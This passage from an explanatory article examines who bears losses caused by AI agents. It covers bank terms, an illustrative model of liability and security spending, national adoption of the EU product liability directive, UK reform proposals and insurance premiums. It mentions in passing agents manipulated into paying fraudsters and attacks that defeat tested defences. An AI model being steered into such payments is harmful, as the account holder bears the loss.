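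Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes similar blocks at Charles Schwab and Citigroup. Under JPMorgan's new terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk and, under terms dated 24 November 2026, treats every payment an agent makes as authorised. It also disclaims any duty to monitor the agent.

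If Anna banked with Wells Fargo, the payment to the fraudster would count as one she had authorised under her contract. The contracts are American, and European banks operate under different payment laws, but these contracts show how a loss can fall on the person least able to inspect the agent. Neither the bank nor the seller then saves much by preventing the loss.

The banks have reasonable security concerns, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems. They also have money at stake. An agent could move savings to accounts that pay more interest, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year.

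A seller can also choose to cover some losses. Meta offered its personal agent, Muse, with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The cover includes damage, loss and price drops, so it seems designed to protect purchases more than money in a bank account.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights finds that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability by contract to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm.

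### When liability would pay for a security feature

A company that considered only its legal costs would add a security feature if the compensation it avoided exceeded the cost of the feature:

$$q \, s \, V > C$$

Here $V$ is the harm the feature prevents in a year, $s$ is the share of that harm for which victims can legally claim compensation, and $q$ is the share of claimable harm for which they receive it. $C$ is the yearly cost of the feature, including sales the company loses because the feature makes the agent less convenient.

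The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has 500,000 users, and each year one in 1,000 suffers €2,000 of harm. A new feature would prevent 80 per cent of these 500 incidents, so $V$ is €800,000. The feature costs €300,000 a year.

| Share of harm that victims can claim | Share of claimable harm compensated | Compensation avoided | Does liability alone justify the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
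| 100% | 100% | €800,000 | Yes |
| 100% | 50% | €400,000 | Yes |
| 40% | 50% | €160,000 | No |
| 40% | 90% | €288,000 | No |

The feature prevents the same harm in every row. If victims receive compensation for half of the claimable harm, the company has a reason to add the feature only if victims can claim for more than 75 per cent of the total harm. Better access to evidence raises $q$, and lawsuits that an organisation brings for many consumers can raise it too. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that every EU country must now allow such suits for consumer protection. But the last row shows that even a high rate of compensation may not make up for harm that the law leaves out.

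Limits on claims can also change which security feature a company chooses. Suppose an undo button for deleted files and a check on payments each cost €100,000. The undo button prevents €300,000 of harm, all of it claimable, while the payment check prevents €500,000, none of it claimable. If half of the claimable harm leads to compensation, the undo button saves the company €150,000 and the payment check saves it nothing. The company would add the undo button, even though the payment check prevents more harm.

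Real companies also worry about their reputation, their contracts and other laws, so they may add features that this calculation would not justify. A company might underestimate its future liability, because no court has yet decided what people can expect from an agent.

### National laws before the deadline

The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU governments had to adopt by 9 December 2026. Until a country adopts its law, consumers there generally can't use the directive against a company. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished adopting theirs. Twelve other countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

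Germany published its law on 27 October, apparently after Eversheds Sutherland made its count. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order companies outside a lawsuit to provide evidence. If Anna sued the seller of her agent, the court could ask the provider of the agent's model for documents too. The provider could refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and its failure to provide documents wouldn't create a presumption against the seller.

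The directive leaves countries little freedom to set stricter or weaker rules, but Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty. This makes it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions.

The 1985 directive still covers products that were on the market before 9 December. It may not cover agents for long, because the new rules treat a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification is a software update. An agent launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new law if a 2027 update let it control a bank account for the first time.

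### Proposals for wider liability

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. The proposal would have helped people suing under fault-based national laws, some of which cover losses that the product directive omits. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left.

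The Parliament debated the subject on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act that would also cover testing and development. This would address the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed.

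Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member of the European Parliament, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules. The Act can require precautions and fine companies that neglect them, but those fines don't compensate victims. Her objection is stronger as an argument for waiting, since parts of the Act aren't yet in force and nobody knows how well they will work.

Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that Italy has acted on its own through Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. The decree gives anyone harmed by an AI system new ways to obtain evidence, establishes a rebuttable presumption that the system caused the harm, and lets victims sue the liability insurer directly. It also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards from high-risk AI systems in a way that endangers life or safety.

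The EU directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, although Northern Ireland must adopt it under an agreement between the UK and the EU. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, published *Product liability* on 8 October. *Product liability* proposes treating software and AI systems as products, and the Commission is accepting responses until 14 January 2027. Its final report is due in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

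Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes an unusual proposal for cases where a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The defendant could accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at 50 per cent of the full amount, or try to disprove it and risk paying in full. This might spare both sides a long argument about how a model works. Like the EU, the Law Commission would allow compensation for destroyed data but not for leaked data.

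### How insurers could put a price on security

Liability insurers pay claims against the developers they cover, so insurance would weaken developers' reasons to prevent accidents if every developer paid the same premium. Insurers can avoid this by charging less for safer products.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer charges €60,000 a year for an agent that can email anyone and €40,000 for one that checks recipients. If the check costs €15,000 a year, the developer saves €5,000 a year by adding it. Its managers can compare these amounts without estimating how likely an attack is, because the insurer has already done so.

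*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers set premiums this way. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the other contributors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers and brokers would profit from a larger market for AI insurance, and developers could sell more agents if customers could insure them. Researchers from universities and policy institutes also contributed, but only Trout's authorship implies agreement with every claim.

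Most insurance for agents is called silent coverage. A general policy against hacking or professional mistakes may cover an agent simply because nobody mentioned agents when writing it. The insurer then hasn't charged for the risk, and a developer gets no discount for reducing it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which keeps them from taking on a risk they haven't priced but leaves companies uninsured against it.

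Trout and colleagues think insurers underestimate the danger. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risks adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

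Insurers also lack reliable data on losses. They can estimate next year's car accidents from past ones, but agents and attacks change so quickly that last year's claims may be of little use in predicting next year's. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents, and tests in which specialists attack an agent before an insurer sets the premium. Insurers would use the test results in place of some of the missing claims data.

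Such tests could also help with the conflict of interest that Anderson found in security evaluations paid for by the vendor. An insurer that accepts a lenient test may have to pay for the resulting losses, which gives it a reason to be strict. But attackers who adapt have defeated many defences that passed fixed tests, so an insurer could still set the premium too low after a good result.

The premium would also reflect gaps in the law. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so it has little reason to offer a discount for checks on an agent's payments if the user bears the loss when the agent sends money to a fraudster. Insurance against a company's own losses could reward protections that the directive doesn't, such as a control that stops an agent from deleting the company's customer database.

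Trout and colleagues expect that large companies could buy billions in cover for agents by 2030 if the industry cooperates. This may be difficult because, by their own evidence, three providers supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one flaw could cause claims from thousands of policyholders at once. They therefore suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. Under such a policy, a small company selling an email agent could have every recommended control in place and still be uninsured for damage caused by a flaw in the model it rents.
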